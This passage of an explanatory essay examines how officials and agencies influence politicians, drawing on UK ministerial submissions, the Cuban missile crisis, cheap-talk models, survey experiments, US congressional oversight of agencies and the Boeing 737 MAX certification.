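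The political scientist Johan Christensen compared finance officials in New Zealand and Ireland. He found that New Zealand's were mostly specialist economists with firm views on tax policy, which they pressed on politicians. The country became a pioneer of free-market tax reform. Ireland's officials were generalists who followed their politicians much more closely, and Irish tax policy stayed conventional. Researchers have also run experiments on officials and politicians, in which they can set what each side wants in advance.

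Bach found little evidence that officials shape policy for personal gain. He thinks it more plausible that organisations develop their own view of a problem and their staff come to share it. This fits the account of former minister Kitty Ussher, quoted by Keenan and Thomas, who said that a new minister is plugged into a machine with a very clear idea of what its minister should do, "regardless of who that person actually is".

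### Advisers, outsiders and written orders

The remedy ministers use most is to appoint special advisers. Advisers can read a submission before it reaches the minister, question officials while they are still drafting it and ask for options they left out. In some departments, nothing goes to the minister without an adviser's approval. But advisers have to get through the same paperwork as the minister. One told the Institute for Government that he or she handled about 80 decisions a night by "pattern matching", which meant recalling what the minister had said about something similar three months earlier. An adviser hired to check the officials' guesses was therefore guessing too. Advisers also tend to leave when their minister does.

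A minister can bring in outsiders to review the department's work. As work and pensions secretary, Iain Duncan Smith asked a "red team" to review Universal Credit, which merged six benefits into one payment. A review like this breaks the department's information monopoly, at least on one subject. But a minister has to suspect a problem before asking for a review, and can't request one for each of forty submissions a day.

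The third remedy is to put disagreement on record. Each department has an accounting officer, usually the permanent secretary, who answers to Parliament for how it spends money. If a minister wants to do something that the accounting officer considers improper, unworkable or poor value, the officer can ask for a written order to proceed, called a ministerial direction. The minister then becomes accountable for the spending. Since 2011, the government's default has been to publish these orders unless they must stay confidential, according to *Ministerial Directions*, its collection of them. Peter Riddell, then head of the Institute for Government, told Civil Service World that a long and vigorous argument precedes such an order, and that the permanent secretary wants it as protection in front of a parliamentary committee.

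Directions are rare. The Institute for Government (2021) counted an average of fewer than three a year in the decade before 2020, and 19 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. A low count could mean that officials seldom object or that their objections usually work, and the Institute says that ministers who receive such a warning normally choose something else. The count is therefore ambiguous in the same way as the count of rejected submissions. It is also incomplete, since the government does not publish information on confidential directions, as the Treasury minister James Murray told Parliament in March 2026 (*Ministerial Powers*).

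Directions also apply only when a minister wants something and her officials object. A minister who suspects that her officials have left out the best option has no equivalent procedure.

### The system in 2026

Keenan and Thomas, who interviewed ministers, advisers and officials over a year, concluded that ministers' trust in the civil service had collapsed. Interviewees complained that officials were strongly biased towards the status quo and agreed too readily, but few thought officials were trying to obstruct ministers. They described officials who said yes to things that couldn't be done and then went quiet, or who built trackers and meetings around a minister's throwaway remarks. Keenan and Thomas didn't check these perceptions by observation, but the complaints suggest that an official who concentrates on anticipating a minister's wishes may stop telling her things she needs to know.

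Ministers bear some of the responsibility. The Institute for Government's *Ministers reflect on the civil service* argues that they set the conditions in which officials work, and recent conditions haven't encouraged frankness. Starmer said in December 2024 that too many people in Whitehall were comfortable in "the tepid bath of managed decline". In 2026 the government sacked Sir Olly Robbins, the top official at the Foreign Office, after a scandal over the former ambassador Peter Mandelson. Bryer (2026) judged in *The ministerial-civil service relations reset hasn’t gone to plan* that relations between ministers and officials had got worse since Labour took office.

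Re:State's *Why we should listen to the civil servants* (2026) reports that Burnham reorganised the centre of government within days of becoming prime minister, and that the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, is reviewing the civil service. Civil servants still advise ministers through written submissions. In November the Institute for Government's *How to improve the ministerial submissions system* (2026) called the system "outdated and dysfunctional" and criticised it for generating too much paperwork.

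One change addresses the options that officials drop before ministers see them. In *The Simplification and Agency of Government*, the government says that ministers may properly take a decision with a high legal risk as long as there is a tenable legal argument for it. It also wants its lawyers to suggest alternatives when they see a serious legal obstacle to a policy. Ministers might then see some options that officials would previously have dropped as too risky, although the lawyers would choose which alternatives to suggest.

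## What officials tell politicians: the Cuban missile crisis and experiments in five political systems

If a minister asks for an option that her officials left out, they can still tell her it won't work. When she has no other source, she has to decide whether to believe them. President John F. Kennedy was in this position in October 1962, after American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba.

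### The air strike of October 1962

Kennedy's advisers soon narrowed the choice to bombing the missiles or blockading the island. At first most of them wanted a "surgical" strike, a small raid on the missiles alone. *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962* quotes Theodore Sorensen, a Kennedy aide, as recalling that this idea initially appealed to almost everyone, including the president.

The best-known account of what happened next is *Essence of Decision* (1971), by the political scientist Graham Allison. The advisers left the details to the Air Force, which already had plans for attacking Cuba. Its planners proposed as many as 500 sorties (flights by one aircraft) against missile sites, storage depots, airports and artillery. They dismissed the smaller, surgical strike without studying it, because they had classed the missiles as "mobile". On Sunday 21 October Kennedy asked about the surgical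 strike again, and General Walter Sweeney, who commanded the tactical air forces, said he couldn't guarantee more than 90% success. Kennedy stayed with the blockade. The following week, civilian experts found that moving one of these "mobile" missiles took six days. Allison concluded that the surgical strike had been feasible all along. In *How bureaucrats shape political decisions*, Blom-Hansen, Baekgaard and Serritzlew (2021) write that Kennedy had forgotten the lesson "Never rely on experts" from the failed Bay of Pigs invasion.

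The records of that Sunday meeting show the generals in a better light. In Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Sweeney describes a plan for about 250 sorties that, even in the best conditions, would probably miss some of the known missiles. General Maxwell Taylor, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), said the best they could offer was destroying 90% of the known missiles. Because those were probably no more than 60% of the missiles on the island, even that strike might have destroyed only 54% of the total and left nearly half intact. The civilians' discovery about mobility didn't solve this problem, since nobody could bomb missiles they hadn't found.

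The generals didn't hide the smaller raid either. Taylor told the other chiefs that afternoon that Sweeney had asked for 150 more planes to hit the missiles and 500 for "the whole job". According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*, Kennedy had replied that if they struck at all, they would do the whole job. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense* also records that everyone agreed military action must include an invasion. One participant later recalled in Time that Kennedy asked Sweeney whether he was certain of destroying all the missiles, a standard so high that an honest general would have had to say no even about a good plan.

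Still, the chiefs had a reason to play down the small raid. On 16 October they had agreed that they would rather do nothing than attack only the medium-range missiles, according to University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. Three days later, after Kennedy had left a meeting with them, his hidden tape recorder caught General David Shoup of the Marines complaining about doing things "piecemeal" and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force agreeing, as History News Network reports. We can't tell whether this coloured their estimates. Allison mostly blamed routine, because the planners had answered a new question with the sort of plan they already had. (He was illustrating a general theory of how organisations behave, which Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, thought needed substantial reformulation.)

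If the chiefs did hope to push Kennedy into a large attack, they failed. They recommended a massive strike without warning, and Kennedy chose a blockade instead. Their control of military information let them make the middle option look unworkable, but he still chose between the other two. He also had a moral reason to avoid bombing, since some of his advisers compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor.

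The generals' pessimism about a small raid may have done some good. According to the National Security Archive, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, thought a strike would kill Soviet technicians and force the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to "respond in kind", with no sure way of limiting the fighting. If he was right, the generals steered Kennedy away from a much worse risk than the one they described.

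### What a biased expert can credibly say

Kennedy could see that his generals wanted a bigger attack than he did. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a decision-maker can learn from an expert whose aims she knows differ from her own, when the expert can say anything without penalty and she can't check it.

Suppose the true state is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. For example, the state could be the size of a threat, and the action could be the size of the force to send. The decision-maker wants her action to match the true state. The expert knows the state but wants an action that exceeds it by b. Both know b.

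If b = 0.1 and she believes whatever number he gives her, he will say 0.5 when the truth is 0.4. She can work this out, so she subtracts 0.1 from what he says. He expects that and says 0.6, so no exact number he gives her is credible.

A vague statement can be believable. Suppose he only says "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". If she believes him, she picks the middle of the range he names, which is 0.15 or 0.65. He then compares those two actions with the one he wants.

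| True state | Action he wants | Distance from 0.15 | Distance from 0.65 | What he says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.35 | below |
| 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.26 | below |
| 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.24 | above |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.05 | above |

He tells the truth every time. When the state is 0.2 he would like to exaggerate a little, but the only exaggeration available would get him 0.65, which is far more than he wants.

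The dividing line has to be at 0.3. If it were at 0.5, she would choose 0.25 or 0.75, and an expert who saw 0.45 would want 0.55 and say "above". For him to be honest on both sides of a line at c, the action he wants when the state is exactly c must be halfway between her two responses:

c + b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b.

If b is 0.1, c is 0.3, but if b is 0.25, c is 0 and "below" no longer describes any range. He would say "above" whatever he had seen, so she would do best to ignore him and choose 0.5.

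An expert whose aims are closer to hers can tell her more. Each range must be wider than the one below it by 4b, because he is always tempted to report a higher range and only a big enough jump in her decision deters him. With b = 0.1, three ranges would need a total width of more than 1.2, too much to fit between 0 and 1. With b = 0.01, up to seven ranges fit.

The expert's bias leaves both of them worse off because he can tell her less, and it doesn't raise her action on average. With b = 0.1 her average action is 0.5, the same as the average state. Her loss, measured as the square of the distance between her action and the truth, averages 0.083 if she hears nothing and 0.031 if he can say "below" or "above". If she let him decide, the action would always be 0.1 too high, but her loss would be only 0.01. So she would do better to hand over the decision, much as in Aghion and Tirole's model,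 and this is still true at b = 0.25.

All this depends on her knowing b. If she thinks he wants what she wants, she will take his numbers at face value, and he can add 0.1 each time and get exactly the action he prefers. An adviser with aims of his own therefore gains a lot from looking as if he has none. (A second expert who is biased the other way can help her, though only if the two don't collude.)

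### Claims that can be checked

The result is very different if the expert has to show evidence, which he can withhold but can't forge. Suppose he has a report that reveals the true state, and she knows he has it. If the state is 0.9, he shows her the report, because silence would make her guess something lower. She therefore knows that a silent expert has seen something below 0.9, and she lowers her guess when he is silent. That gives an expert who has seen 0.8 a reason to show his report too, and so on down the scale. Economists call this unravelling. In the end he shows her everything except the lowest state, which she can work out from his silence. This works even with b = 0.25, when his word alone would not be credible.

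A minister can treat an official's silence as an admission only if she knows what reports he has. If he might really have none, he can withhold an unwelcome study and tell her that nobody has looked into the question.

The Air Force made claims of both kinds in 1962. Anybody with the right training could check whether the missiles were mobile, and the civilians did, about a week too late to affect the first decision. The only way to check the 90% figure was to fly the raid. The planners had never studied the small raid in detail, so Kennedy couldn't have demanded to see a detailed study of it.

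### Testing officials and politicians

A single crisis can't show how often officials use information to steer politicians. Blom-Hansen and colleagues argue that officials can do this only if they are willing to, if politicians rely on what officials tell them, and if the way officials present information changes what politicians want. They tested each condition with survey experiments on politicians and officials in five political systems, and found evidence for all three.

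Blom-Hansen and colleagues used a list experiment because most officials would say no if asked directly whether they slant their advice. They randomly gave some officials a list of harmless statements and gave others the same list plus a statement about using information to influence decisions. Each official reported only how many statements they agreed with. If the first group agreed with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, for example, about 40% of officials must agree with the extra statement, although nobody can tell which officials. The method measures whether officials are willing to do this in general, not whether they have done it in a particular case.

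Politicians also have a reason to be less than frank, because relying heavily on officials could make them look incompetent. The researchers therefore gave them a decision board, a screen of closed boxes holding information from different sources, and recorded which boxes they clicked open instead of asking which sources they used. Christensen and Moynihan (2020), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, used a similar board with 718 Danish councillors, who had to decide which of two schools performed better. Although 72% opened all ten boxes, councillors who only had to pick a school spent an average of just 24 seconds or so with the boxes open, and those who also had to justify their choice spent about 29. A board like this leaves out much of what shapes a real choice of source, such as who is in the building and whom the politician trusts.

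Some separate evidence suggests that politicians want the kind of information officials usually compile. In a field experiment in Denmark, described in *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To*, Senninger and Seeberg emailed more than 6,000 political candidates and offered each a report on a randomly assigned subject. The candidates were more interested in statistics and public opinion than in news stories or what rival parties were talking about, according to PoliSciData's *Why Politicians Click*.

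An experiment with 1,406 Italian local politicians, run partly by the same researchers as the five-system study, gives an idea of how much presentation matters. Some read that 90% of school meals met national standards, some read that 10% did not, and some read both figures. They then chose how much to change school lunch fees to pay for improvements, from a 5% cut to a 10% rise. Those who read about the failures chose an average rise of 4.5%, compared with 3.6% for those who read about the successes and 3.8% for those who saw both figures. The difference between the first two groups is modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but an official could produce it without writing anything false. Fewer than one in ten of the politicians invited took part, so the size of the effect may be different among the rest.

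Results like these suggest that officials have influence beyond agenda control. In *The Political Power of Bureaucrats*, Blom-Hansen, Bækgaard and Serritzlew argue that the classic literature underestimated officials because it concentrated on which options reach politicians. They think officials can also change which option a politician prefers. The Oregon officials couldn't do this in the setter model, where voters' preferences were fixed.

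### Politicians who misread the evidence

Politicians don't simply absorb what officials give them. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2017), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues surveyed 954 Danish city councillors, 39% of the country's total. They first asked whether the councillors preferred public or private provision of services. Later, they showed each councillor a small table of invented figures and asked which of two providers was doing better.

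In one version, a school had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied ones, while another had 47 and 9. The second school has the higher share of satisfied parents, but the first has more than twice as many, so the councillors had to work out the proportions to answer correctly. When the researchers called the providers A and B, between 73% and 77% of the councillors got it right, and their political views made no significant difference.

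Then the researchers labelled one provider public and the other private. When the kind of provider a councillor strongly preferred had the better figures, the chance of a correct answer was between 84% and 98%. When it had the worse figures, the chance was between 38% and 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. The pattern appeared for schools and also for road maintenance, which is less politically contested, though for roads it was statistically clear only when the private firm did better.

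In another experiment, more evidence didn't reduce the effect of the councillors' existing views. They saw one, three or five rows of figures, all favouring the same provider. Where the private provider did better, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and strongest opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one row to 50 with five. Most of the growth came from councillors who liked the result, who answered correctly more often when there were more rows. Accuracy hardly changed among those who disliked it. Where the public provider did better, the gap grew by a similar amount, but that growth wasn't statistically significant.

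Baekgaard and colleagues think the most likely explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people interpret information to reach the conclusion they want. They can't rule out that some councillors used the label as a shortcut, or drew on what they already believed about public and private schools, although the question told them to use only the figures. The figures were also fictitious, and nothing depended on the answer. Ordinary Danes who took the same tests were about equally biased.

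One might expect politicians to be more careful when they have to defend their judgement. Christensen and Moynihan told some councillors that they would have to write an argument suitable for someone who disagreed with them. The gap between welcome and unwelcome evidence widened from 35 to 54 percentage points. For members of the public it narrowed, from 51 to 34, though the evidence for that change is weaker. The widening came from councillors who had been in office for at least five years, and newly elected ones showed no such effect. Faced with unwelcome figures, the experienced councillors more often argued from something else, such as fairness or the training of staff. Being a politician seems to teach people to treat a request for reasons as a debate. (These councillors answered in the same weeks of 2014 as those in the earlier paper, so the two results aren't really independent.)

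Politicians do sometimes act on evidence. *How Research Affects Policy* describes a field experiment with 1,818 Brazilian mayors. Researchers invited a random group of them to hear about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. More than a year later, mayors who had heard the research were 10 percentage points more likely to be sending the letters, according to Columbia Business School's *Hope After All*. This is stronger evidence than a survey answer because it measures actual policy. But the letters were cheap and raised money, and few mayors were likely to be committed to opposing them.

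Kennedy had also favoured the surgical strike, but he accepted advice that it wouldn't work, even though he could hardly redo the generals' estimate himself. The councillors had all the figures in front of them, and many still got the answer wrong. Politicians therefore don't always accept a claim more readily when they can check it themselves.

This limits an adviser's power mainly on questions where the politician already has a firm view. An official is unlikely to talk a committed privatiser out of privatising by supplying more information. But officials face much less resistance when the minister has no view to defend, as was the case for many of the decisions that Page and Jenkins's civil servants worked on, such as the formula behind a "fairer" grant.

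Councillors' resistance to what officials tell them doesn't reliably protect them from bad advice. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the decision-maker discounts advice according to the expert's bias, but the councillors discounted it according to their own, and would presumably have treated honest and dishonest officials' figures alike. An official who understands this can exploit it. If he wants a councillor to read a table accurately, he can call the providers A and B. If the figures favour a provider that he and the councillor both dislike, he can print the names, and there is a fair chance that the councillor will misread the table even though it is accurate.

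## Congress and its agencies: how policy moves after a law is passed

Officials who carry out a law can sometimes change policy without persuading any politician. An American law on air pollution, for example, may let a federal agency decide how strict the limits are and which factories must pay to meet them. If the agency chooses something lawmakers never agreed to, they can pass another law to reverse it. But a new law normally needs the agreement of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president, and one of them may like what the agency did.

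### Drift on a line

Suppose pollution rules can range from 0 (no regulation) to 10 (the strictest possible). The House wants 2, the president 4 and the Senate 6, and each prefers a policy closer to its own number. There is no regulation yet, so the House will accept anything up to 4, which is as close to 2 as 0 is, and the three enact 4.

The agency that carries out the law wants policy at 8, and it writes rules that set it at 6. The House and the president would like to go back to 4, but the Senate wants 6 and won't pass a bill to do so. This shift is called bureaucratic drift. The agency can't propose laws, but it has changed the reversion, the policy that stays in place if Congress does nothing, to 6.

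The agency has no reason to go further. If it went to 7, all three would prefer 6, so they would pass a new law between 5 and 6. They wouldn't get back to 4, because a Senate facing 7 would refuse anything below 5.

Any policy between 2 and 6 is safe from reversal, because any move would make at least one of the three worse off. Elections can change this range after a law has passed. The table keeps the law at 4 and varies what the three want when the agency acts.

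| House | President | Senate | Policies safe from reversal | Where an agency that wants 8 takes policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | only 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 to 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 to 6 | 6 |
| 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 to 9 | 8 |

The more the agency's principals disagree, the more room it has. In the last row it gets everything it wants.

In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989) set out a version of this model with two dimensions: how strict the rules are and how much they favour existing factories over new ones. They note that the president can bring policy back more easily than Congress can, because he can dismiss the heads of many agencies and issue executive orders without the approval of either chamber. In the example, he could return policy to 4 on his own. So the model fits best when the president can't replace the head of the agency,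 or doesn't want to.

### Niskanen's budgets

In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen assumed that officials want the largest budget they can get and that only they know what their work really costs.

In a simple example, an agency inspects factories at a true cost of $60 per inspection. Forty inspections are worth $3,200 to the legislators and cost $2,400, leaving a gain of $800, the most they can get from any number of inspections. Later inspections find fewer problems, so eighty are worth only $4,800, which is also what they cost. The agency offers only eighty inspections for $4,800. Legislators who don't know the costs can't tell that forty would cost $2,400, so they accept. The agency ends up twice as big as it should be, and the legislators gain nothing from having it.

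The main objection, which Miller and Moe developed in 1983, is that legislators don't have to wait for an offer. They can make the agency name a price per inspection before they say how many they want. Suppose they would buy 40 inspections at $60 each but only 30 at $70. The agency's budget would be $2,400 at the lower price and $2,100 at the higher one, so even an agency that cares only about money should quote its true cost. But if the legislators need inspections so badly that they would buy nearly as many at a higher price, and the agency knows this, it has good reason to exaggerate its costs.

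Bendor and Moe (1985) also pointed out that formal modelers had avoided combining agencies, politicians and interest groups in a single model, although researchers agreed that politicians and interest groups both mattered.

### Control through procedure

If lawmakers can't reliably undo drift, they have to prevent it. They can write exactly what they want into the law, but only if they know what that is. In 1970, nobody knew what it would cost to clean up air pollution or how much cleanup was technically possible, and an agency needed some freedom to respond to what it learned.

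McCubbins and colleagues argued, first in 1987 and then more fully in 1989, that lawmakers deal with this by controlling how an agency makes decisions. The House, the Senate and the president each know that an agency might move policy against them, but none knows which of them will lose. So when they pass the law, all three have reason to agree on procedures meant to keep the agency close to their bargain even if no politician is watching.

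Congress can influence an agency's decisions by setting who must provide evidence and how much is required. In 1989 a drug company had to prove that a drug was safe before selling it, whereas a chemical stayed on the market unless someone proved it dangerous. When the evidence was unclear, the drug rule favoured caution and the chemical rule favoured the manufacturer. An agency with a small research budget and a demanding standard of proof will also depend more on information from the industry. Lawmakers can use such rules to "stack the deck" for the groups they want to help, without having to predict particular decisions.

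Procedural rules also force agencies to work slowly and in public. In the most formal type of rulemaking, an agency announces that it is considering a change and invites comments. It often publishes a provisional rule and invites comments again. It then holds a hearing at which witnesses are cross-examined, and it must explain why it rejected the alternatives. Using AI to draft the rule doesn't remove any of these steps. Politicians therefore hear about a change before it becomes the policy that stays in place unless Congress acts.

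But a warning alone won't help the House in the earlier example. If the agency announces a move from 4 to 6, the Senate will block a law to stop the move, just as it would later block a law to reverse it. The House needs a bargain that covers other subjects too. McCubbins and colleagues suggest riders, clauses in spending bills that forbid an agency to spend money on a particular case. When one bill contains many riders, each chamber may accept some it dislikes in order to keep the others.

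### Clean air, 1970 to 1977

Their main example is the Clean Air Act. Amendments in 1970 required the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national air quality standards. The EPA concluded that the amendments didn't require it to protect air already cleaner than the standards. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued, and in 1972 a federal court ruled that the EPA had to reject state plans that let clean air deteriorate. In 1974, the EPA issued rules to prevent "significant deterioration".

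McCubbins and colleagues think Congress hadn't intended this. They argue that the ruling suited the House, where members from the industrial Northeast and Midwest held 22 of the 43 seats on the responsible committee by 1977. Strict rules for clean areas discouraged new factories there and so protected old ones elsewhere. The Senate gives more weight to thinly populated states that wanted those factories. President Nixon's administration unsuccessfully asked Congress to remove the requirement. After years of argument, Congress passed amendments in 1977 that differed little in substance from the EPA's rules.

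This fits the drift model, although a court caused the drift and the agency at first resisted it. But it is also consistent with Congress having come to like the policy. In 1976 the Senate voted 74 to 17 against a proposal to suspend any standards stricter than the national ones while a commission studied the question. That vote makes it unlikely that most senators wanted to get rid of the policy.

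The case is better evidence that lawmakers think procedure matters. In 1977 the House wanted the EPA to meet a higher standard of evidence and to allow cross-examination at its hearings. Existing companies supported most of this. They had the information and could pay for lawyers, while most of the factories that would face the strictest rules didn't exist yet. The House also wanted a veto that either chamber could use alone, which would have solved its problem in the example. The Senate refused, and in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down vetoes of this kind.

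The House and Senate also fought over car warranties. The 1970 law made manufacturers guarantee their pollution controls for five years or 50,000 miles, and independent mechanics feared that drivers would take all their repairs to authorised dealers. The House wanted to cut this to 18 months or 18,000 miles and let the EPA lengthen it only if the Federal Trade Commission agreed. The commission had already warned that the warranties could harm competition, so its veto would probably have kept them short. Congress settled on two years or 24,000 miles and gave the commission no veto. According to McCubbins and colleagues, most such attempts to use procedure to favour a particular outcome failed because other legislators saw what they were for.

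Evidence on whether these procedures work is mixed. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examines a reform of how Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, paid doctors. The agency had to publish its plans and take comments. It responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall than to those the reform was supposed to benefit, which is the opposite of what deck-stacking predicts. This shows that the procedure didn't give Congress influence over the agency, though Congress may have had influence in other ways.

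*Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements* uses the EPA's enforcement record from 1977 to 1985 to measure the effect of Ronald Reagan's presidency. It concludes that elected politicians have limited influence over an agency that has plenty of resources and is eager to use them.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Procedures also affect what politicians learn after a decision. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways of overseeing an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself, for instance by auditing a sample of the agency's decisions. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives outsiders the means to find out what the agency is doing and to complain, and investigates when they do. Politicians tend to prefer fire alarms because they require less time and let them take credit for helping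 people with grievances.

A fire alarm works only if someone outside the agency notices the harm, traces it to the agency and can complain to a politician who will listen. If an agency lets a factory pour red dye into a river, people fishing there will know the same day. If it lets the factory release an odourless chemical that slightly raises the risk of cancer twenty years later, probably nobody will complain, though a patrol that took water samples might find it. Fire alarms also favour people who are already organised. A trade association can pay somebody to read every proposed rule, but a million customers who each lose a dollar a year are unlikely to.

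People who complain have their own aims, so a politician has to decide how far to believe them, as with Crawford and Sobel's biased expert. Even a true complaint may not change policy. In the drift example, the House learns from an alarm that policy has moved to 6, but the Senate still won't move it back. Hall and Miler (2008) noted that scholars knew far less about why individual legislators step in than about the procedures meant to alert them.

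Congress seems to do more checking than the fire-alarm argument might suggest. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that it oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, examined more than 14,000 "infractions" by agencies and concluded that oversight has a significant effect on what agencies do, although Congress is badly organised for it. Homeland security is a familiar example, and Clinton (2014) quotes the former congressman Lee Hamilton's complaint that overlapping committees had left oversight there in "an unsatisfactory state". This fits Aghion and Tirole's point that agents have more real authority when they answer to several superiors.

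### The Federal Trade Commission

In the 1970s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, became unusually aggressive. It sued the largest oil companies and cereal makers, investigated used-car dealers and undertakers, and tried to restrict television advertising aimed at children. The Senate held angry hearings in 1979, and over the next two years Congress stopped the rules on children's advertising, ended the most controversial investigations and cut back the agency's powers. Many people concluded that the FTC had been out of control and that Congress had only then noticed.

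Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control*, argued that Congress had controlled the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) all along. Their shorter account, *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), pointed out that rare hearings and careless confirmation of appointments don't show that Congress is weak, because Congress will seldom have to punish an agency that fears punishment enough to do what Congress wants.

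To tell the two explanations apart, Weingast and Moran looked at the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC. Until 1976 it contained several committed consumer activists, and as late as 1977 Congress was criticising the FTC for writing rules too slowly. Then the subcommittee shrank from fourteen members to six, only two of whom had served on it before. Weingast and Moran measured senators' views using ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group that gives more liberal senators higher scores. These ratings correctly predicted 82% of individual senators' votes on FTC matters.

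| | 1977 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the whole Senate | 46 | 38 |
| Average for the subcommittee | 57 | 26 |
| Subcommittee chairman | 50 | 32 |

On this account, the FTC's overseers changed in 1979 but the agency itself did not. It already had many cases under way and couldn't drop them quickly. Its chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had been chief of staff of the Senate Commerce Committee and had written much of the legislation the FTC enforced, so he may also have been slow to accept that the old majority was gone.

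Weingast and Moran also examined the FTC's choice of cases from 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the agency brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a consumer law, and a smaller share under an older law that protected small businesses from larger competitors. They took this as evidence that Congress influenced the agency substantially and regularly.

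Terry Moe disputed this in *An Assessment of the Positive Theory of "Congressional Dominance"* (1987). He objected that the theory neglected influences on an agency other than Congress, such as the president, who appoints its commissioners, and its own staff. If the public wanted more consumer protection in the early 1970s, that could have affected the subcommittee, the president's appointments and the FTC's lawyers all at once. The subcommittee's scores would then rise and fall with the caseload even if the subcommittee controlled nothing. Moe had made a similar complaint in 1985 about models limited to one relationship, such as that between Congress and an agency, according to the student notes in Wikisum's *Moe*. Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran* reports serious problems with the 1983 statistics, but it is also a set of student notes, which are weak evidence.

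The estimates also stop in 1976, just before the subcommittee changed, so they can't show how the FTC reacted. Weingast and Moran could only predict from the earlier pattern that the drop in scores would sharply reduce the number of consumer cases. The FTC's retreat is a single event, and by then Congress was using public hearings and new laws. Those show that Congress could stop the agency, which is a weaker claim than saying Congress had steered it for a decade.

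The drift model suggests a third explanation for Weingast and Moran's finding. Suppose the FTC always wanted 8 and the subcommittee could stop any bill that would restrain it. While the subcommittee wanted 6, the FTC could move policy as far as 6. Once the subcommittee wanted something nearer 3, it would no longer block bills to lower policy from 6, so the FTC would have to retreat. The FTC's decisions would closely follow the subcommittee's views, as Weingast and Moran found, even though the agency never shared those views and only relied on the subcommittee to block bills.

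Even if Weingast and Moran are right, a subcommittee can control an agency without Congress as a whole controlling it. They acknowledged this and thought the real problem was that a few members could direct an agency towards their own constituents' interests. An agency can obey six senators and still depart from what the House, the Senate and the president agreed.

Moe continued to criticise this line of research. In *Delegation, Control, and the Study of Public Bureaucracy* (2012), he called its progress astonishing but thought it had neglected fundamental features of bureaucracy in favour of technical questions.

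### When lawmakers leave less to agencies

David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran (1999) measured how much freedom major American laws passed since the Second World War gave the executive branch. They found that Congress gave less when the other party held the presidency, and more in technically complicated fields, where it would have struggled to write the details itself. Postell (2023) similarly describes Congress delegating broadly when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. Under divided government, it delegates more narrowly and to agencies that it insulates from the president.

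John Huber and Charles Shipan (2002) compared laws on the same subject in American states and in parliamentary democracies, treating greater length as a rough sign that a law left less open. They too found that legislators write more detailed laws when they distrust whoever will carry them out. But the legislators also needed the time and skill to write the details, and in the American states the two chambers had to agree on them.

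When the House and the Senate disagree, an agency can drift further without fear of reversal. The disagreement also makes it harder for the two chambers to pass a detailed law that would limit the agency.

Writing detailed laws also has drawbacks. Kathleen Bawn's 1995 article on administrative procedures, as Wikisum summarises it, describes a trade-off between uncertainty about what an agency will do and uncertainty about which regulation is best. If Congress sets a pollution limit in law, it knows what the limit will be, but it may choose the wrong one, and the agency can't correct it when better evidence arrives. A legislature without its own experts also has to get the details from others, often the agency it wants to restrain or the industry that agency regulates.

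## The Boeing 737 MAX: a regulator that depended on the firm it regulated

Regulators also get their details from industry. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an American airliner is safe enough to carry passengers, but it has long let some of the manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. In March 2017 it approved the Boeing 737 MAX, the latest version of a plane it first certified in 1967. By March 2019 two 737 MAX planes had crashed, killing 346 people.

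In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the crashes partly on regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. A regulator may do so because it wants to please a firm, or because it relies on the firm's knowledge and can't tell when the firm is wrong. A regulator may also make a mistake, which isn't capture.

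### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

American law lets the FAA delegate tests, inspections and approvals to qualified people outside government. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers. These figures come from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. For each of Boeing's airliner programmes, the office had two technical staff, some of whom were new engineers with limited experience. They had to judge whatever the FAA hadn't delegated and audit Boeing's unit.

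The FAA delegated because the people who understood the plane worked at Boeing. An engineer who has spent years designing a flight-control system knows things about it that an official would need months to learn. Without such engineers, the FAA would probably need to hire hundreds more of its own, and many of them would have to come from the manufacturers.

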